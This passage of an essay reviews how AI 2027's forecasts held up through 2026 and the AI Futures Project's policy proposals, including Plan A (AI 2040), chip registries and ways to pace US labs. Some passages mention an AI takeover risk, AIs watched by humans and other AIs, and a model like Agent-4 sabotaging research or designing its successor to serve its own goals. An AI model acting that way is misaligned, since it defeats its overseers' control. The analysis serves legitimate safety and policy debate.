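Kokotajlo thought in December that the recent burst of progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, but as of April 2026 it had continued. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

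In August Lifland and colleagues switched to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. This measure avoids the question of which time horizon is enough. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, which gives a date of May 2028.

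The current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its own result too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year. The doubling time relies heavily on the Anthropic surveys, in which the average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

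Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Lifland and his colleagues also still disagreed widely. Brendan Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029, between those of his two co-authors, and Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

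### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 makes enough dated predictions that its pace can be compared with actual progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

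The August estimate was 70–90%. Part of the apparent improvement may come from the authors no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one they missed on SWE-bench. Their worst prediction was how prominent AI would become in public opinion. AI's speedup of research was also far behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

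The authors grade their own predictions, and the choice of measures affects the score. Still, someone who expected AI progress to stall in 2025 would have scored much worse. The grades are weaker evidence about 2027, when the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines that speedup. For about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

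METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

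With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

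On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's two numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster (2^0.8 is about 1.7). They calculated that this factor is five months ahead of AI 2027. Even if the 80% is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for overall progress.

In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The authors concluded that their model had been wrong. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Lifland's forecast changed the most, since three months earlier he had expected even the easier milestone, the Automated Coder, only in 2030.

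Most of their methods point to 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Keeping only the December model runs that match the new speedup gives February, while employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. These methods are not independent, since several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report did the most to change their minds.

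Others reacted similarly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR was more cautious in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

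### The case for later dates

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the April 2025 model added time because real research is not well specified. Commenters on titotal's critique had made the same point about time horizons. Tasks with clear instructions and tests are not representative of an AI company's work, so AI could improve quickly at them while improving slowly at deciding what to try next. The November forecasts partly address this by extrapolating research taste, but researchers have much less data on taste than on coding.

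Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as a thermometer does, so a chart can't show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. "Twice as fast" on a benchmark index means twice as many points per year, but a point gained in 2026 may represent more or less real improvement than a point gained in 2024. Coding uplift is less affected by this problem because it measures time saved, but estimates range from 1.04 to 4.

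Much also depends on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. More automated researchers will have more ideas to test, but they must share limited compute for experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. In the central case of the December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone did not produce a runaway loop. Each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the last, and the doublings sped up in only 38% of simulations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottlenecks at Anthropic. But a company where AI has made research about twice as fast may not yet have reached the limits that would matter at ten times the speed.

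## What the authors ask governments to prepare

AI 2027 is a forecast, and its authors say that even the slowdown ending, in which humans keep control, is not a roadmap. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares that ending to a "hail mary pass" that the authors let succeed to show that success is possible in theory. The authors published their advice to governments separately, between 2024 and 2026. They first called for AI companies to disclose more, and eventually proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years.

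### Disclosure, expertise and a count of chips

The scenario links to *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an October 2024 op-ed in Time by Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and protect whistleblowers. Under such rules, the public in AI 2027 would have learned of Agent-2's abilities in January 2027, when only OpenBrain insiders, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies knew of them.

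In late 2025 the AI Futures Project published a guest post about what the government itself lacks. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, sorts the possible strategies into four plans, and most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the post:

- **Plan A:** the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other complies.
- **Plan B:** the US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages rivals that won't cooperate, and spends the lead on safety research.
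- **Plan C:** a company that is somewhat concerned about safety tries to build and spend a lead with little government involvement.
- **Plan D:** companies race, and only a handful of employees at the leading one work on the risks.

AI 2027's slowdown ending is roughly Plan C, and its race ending is Plan D. So even the ending in which humanity survives follows a strategy that Marsh ranks below Plans A and B.

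To move towards the better plans, Marsh wants Congress to set up a small Joint Select Committee on AGI for two years. Its members would be the best-informed from both houses, and they could subpoena company leaders and handle classified information. AI 2027 treats Congress as too slow to matter, but Marsh values it because it holds a range of opinions and changes less abruptly than the presidency. Marsh also wants the White House and the Commerce Department to recruit AI experts, for example through a reserve corps under the Defense Production Act.

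Marsh's other main proposals concern chips. A registry would record the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. American intelligence agencies could start compiling it without foreign help, because large datacentres are hard to hide. The government would also pay for equipment that lets a datacentre run finished models for users (inference) but not train new ones. Without such equipment, the only sure way to prove a datacentre isn't training a model is to shut it down. That would cost AI companies their main source of income, and they would lobby hard against it.

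Marsh is less sure about protecting models from theft, even though a theft is a turning point in AI 2027. Datacentres secure enough to resist theft by a state would also make it easier to hide an intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research. Similarly, export controls deny China chips now but encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count later.

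### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe Plan A through a second long scenario, which they call a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that the plan is basically an arms control deal, an old idea whose details *AI 2040* tries to work out. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries act as the authors expect they would, including trying to cheat.

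Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president offers China a deal. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describe the steps:

1. Both countries declare their chips and take joint control of the supply of new ones. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and they may now sell only to licensed customers. Sales records help to locate the existing chips, and the authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
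2. All training of new models stops while the two governments negotiate lasting rules. Datacentres continue to serve customers, probably with the inference-only equipment that Marsh had proposed.
3. The chips move to licensed datacentres, or "whitesites", where inspectors from the other country check the monitoring equipment.
4. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries. Each government regulates its own companies, which must publish their research.
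5. In the mid-2030s progress stops again, at AI that matches top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded datacentres, watched by humans and by AIs from other companies and countries.
6. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

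Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies would have to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". If every competitor can read a new algorithm, a company gains little by racing to find it. Openness also lets other companies and countries catch up, which keeps power from ending up with a small group like the scenario's Oversight Committee. Within the United States, a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages, since only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

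Kokotajlo's team has three reasons for not stopping for longer. Arms control treaties tend to collapse eventually. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would, in time, let someone train a dangerous model on hardware small enough to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes halting development until it is safe to continue. It accepts that this would give up America's lead and could leak sensitive information, but considers racing more dangerous. Kokotajlo's team is sympathetic but thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

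Plan A could make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal failed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Tom Davidson calls this surplus "dry tinder". Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new datacentres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would destroy the chips before the rival could take them.

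Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nuclear deterrence works because the weapons can survive an attack, but these datacentres could not. In a false alarm, each side would have reason to seize or destroy them quickly. Canada and Mongolia would also have their own demands. A variant raised in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms. This looks like the better answer, because it leaves less that could set off a crisis and the project itself considers it easier to enforce.

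The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. In late July, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that something like it had a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman reports the project's estimate that such a deal would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply about a 3–10% chance that governments agree to the deal and it holds for the decade the scenario requires. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

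### Slowing American companies first

In AI 2040 the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the United States might start alone. Its authors spent less than a week on the proposals, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They suggest four options:

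- Companies temporarily stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, for example, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. They must publish the safety research, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be helping its competitors.
- Companies may only use AI for AI research if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This delays the point at which a model like Agent-4 could sabotage research or design its successor to serve its own goals.
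- Independent assessors with access to company systems estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit.

The authors like the risk limit best in principle, because it rewards safer methods as well as slower progress. In their example, going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% risk of an AI takeover. Regulation might reduce this risk to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which they translate into a limit of about 1% risk per company per month.

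For three companies over 18 months, such a limit allows a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. But slowing development lengthens the period, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to tighten it. The calculation also assumes that assessors can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk for an event that has never happened.

The usual objection to stopping is that China would win. The authors estimate that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it relies on distilling American models and using American algorithms. If the United States stopped alone, it would therefore gain about a year, while an international deal could gain a decade.

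The team agreed in August that strict limits should apply by the time AI automates coding, at the latest. They disagreed on whether to impose them immediately, partly because they differed on how soon AI would automate coding. By November they all expected the superhuman AI researcher, an even more advanced milestone, in 2027. By their own reasoning, strict limits are due now or very soon.

### Is early planning worth it?

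The argument for planning now is that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2030, that the necessary expertise and technology take years to build, and that governments would lose little by preparing if AGI arrives late.

Many people reject the premise about timing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz replies that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. But people can support more modest preparations without being confident about when superintelligence will arrive. In a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised, participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, but several saw the shortening of expert forecasts as a reason to plan early.

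The claim that preparation takes years has good support. The Center for a New American Security (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could verify rules for datacentres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they would need to install special hardware and build a shared datacentre for confidential checks. Marsh adds that waiting makes verification harder because there will be more chips in the world and China will make more of its own.

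A few years of preparation may take too long. In Plan A, the president acts in 2029, two years after the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher. Friedman notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, some of the core work on inspection has not started or is behind schedule. The project replies that the US government could order a domestic pause today with almost no preparation. An improvised international pause might force each country to switch off most of its AI chips. Preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more reliable, but governments could act without it.

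A congressional committee or a chip registry would cost little. Equipment to verify Plan A would cost more, though initially less than $10 billion, and might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacentre, according to Rodriguez and Cox. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that the best preparations for superintelligence differ from those for slower AI progress, and another that slowing AI would delay useful inventions. These are good objections to an early slowdown, but they are weak arguments against counting chips or hiring experts.

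### Races, power and politics

Telling politicians that AGI is near may make them want to get there first. Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". In testimony to a House committee that June, Beall (2025) tried to distinguish the familiar race with China for economic and military advantage from an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Marsh worries that measures to strengthen America's position, such as preparing to sabotage Chinese datacentres, could make a deal less attractive to Washington. The registry and the inference-only equipment avoid much of this problem because they don't help anyone train a model faster. Marsh's plan to educate officials carries more risk, because the President in AI 2027 comes to understand what is happening and, in one ending, still chooses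 to race.

A government that knows more about AI could use that knowledge to take control of it. Marsh considers this a minor risk, partly because the United States is "fairly coup-resistant" and company leaders acting in secret seem more dangerous. That judgment looks optimistic given that a federal judge found in 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that officials could use subjective risk assessments against a company they dislike, whereas compute shares apply to every company equally. This is a strong reason to prefer compute shares, even though they measure risk less well.

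Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that it assumes the political change it needs. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to grant. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to keep complying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that real agreements narrow what the parties can bargain over later, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does, while Plan A may leave the outcome to brute force.

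Kokotajlo responds that a country's own AI threatens it far more than its own nuclear weapons do, so even the leading power has reason to want limits. He also told Axios that the right policy is worth recommending even to people who are "probably not going to listen". Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the plan, argues that partial versions of it would still help.

Greenblatt's point is the most persuasive because the two sides largely agree on where to begin. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Marsh's first agreement with China would only make AI progress transparent and let each country verify the other's large datacentres, without restricting either. Friedman's objections are much stronger against Plan A's schedule than against these first steps.

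### What officials have done

Axios reports that Vice President Vance read AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Neither is evidence that the scenario changed policy. Officials were also hearing similar warnings from other sources. A week before AI 2027 appeared, Jim Mitre of RAND told senators that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). At a House hearing on China that summer, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

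DefenseScoop reported in December 2025 that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 included a Pentagon "AI Futures Steering Committee" to consider AGI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the news "tentatively promising", though the similar names are not evidence that the committee and the project are connected. The committee could help meet Marsh's request for expertise in the executive branch. So could the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. Neither gives Congress the independent view of AI companies that Marsh wanted from a select committee.

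Congress has moved closer to regulation. According to Semafor, in September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned one to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

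| Proposal | Distinctive feature | How far it meets the authors' requests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could improve the government's knowledge |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | The approval rule would not stop a company from using a model like Agent-4 internally |
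| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Closest to the proposals for slowing American companies |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, by which time the authors expect AI to have taken over AI research.

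An agreement with China is further away, but the US and Chinese governments already have a dialogue on AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US use it to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. Preparing those measures would start the verification work Marsh asked for.
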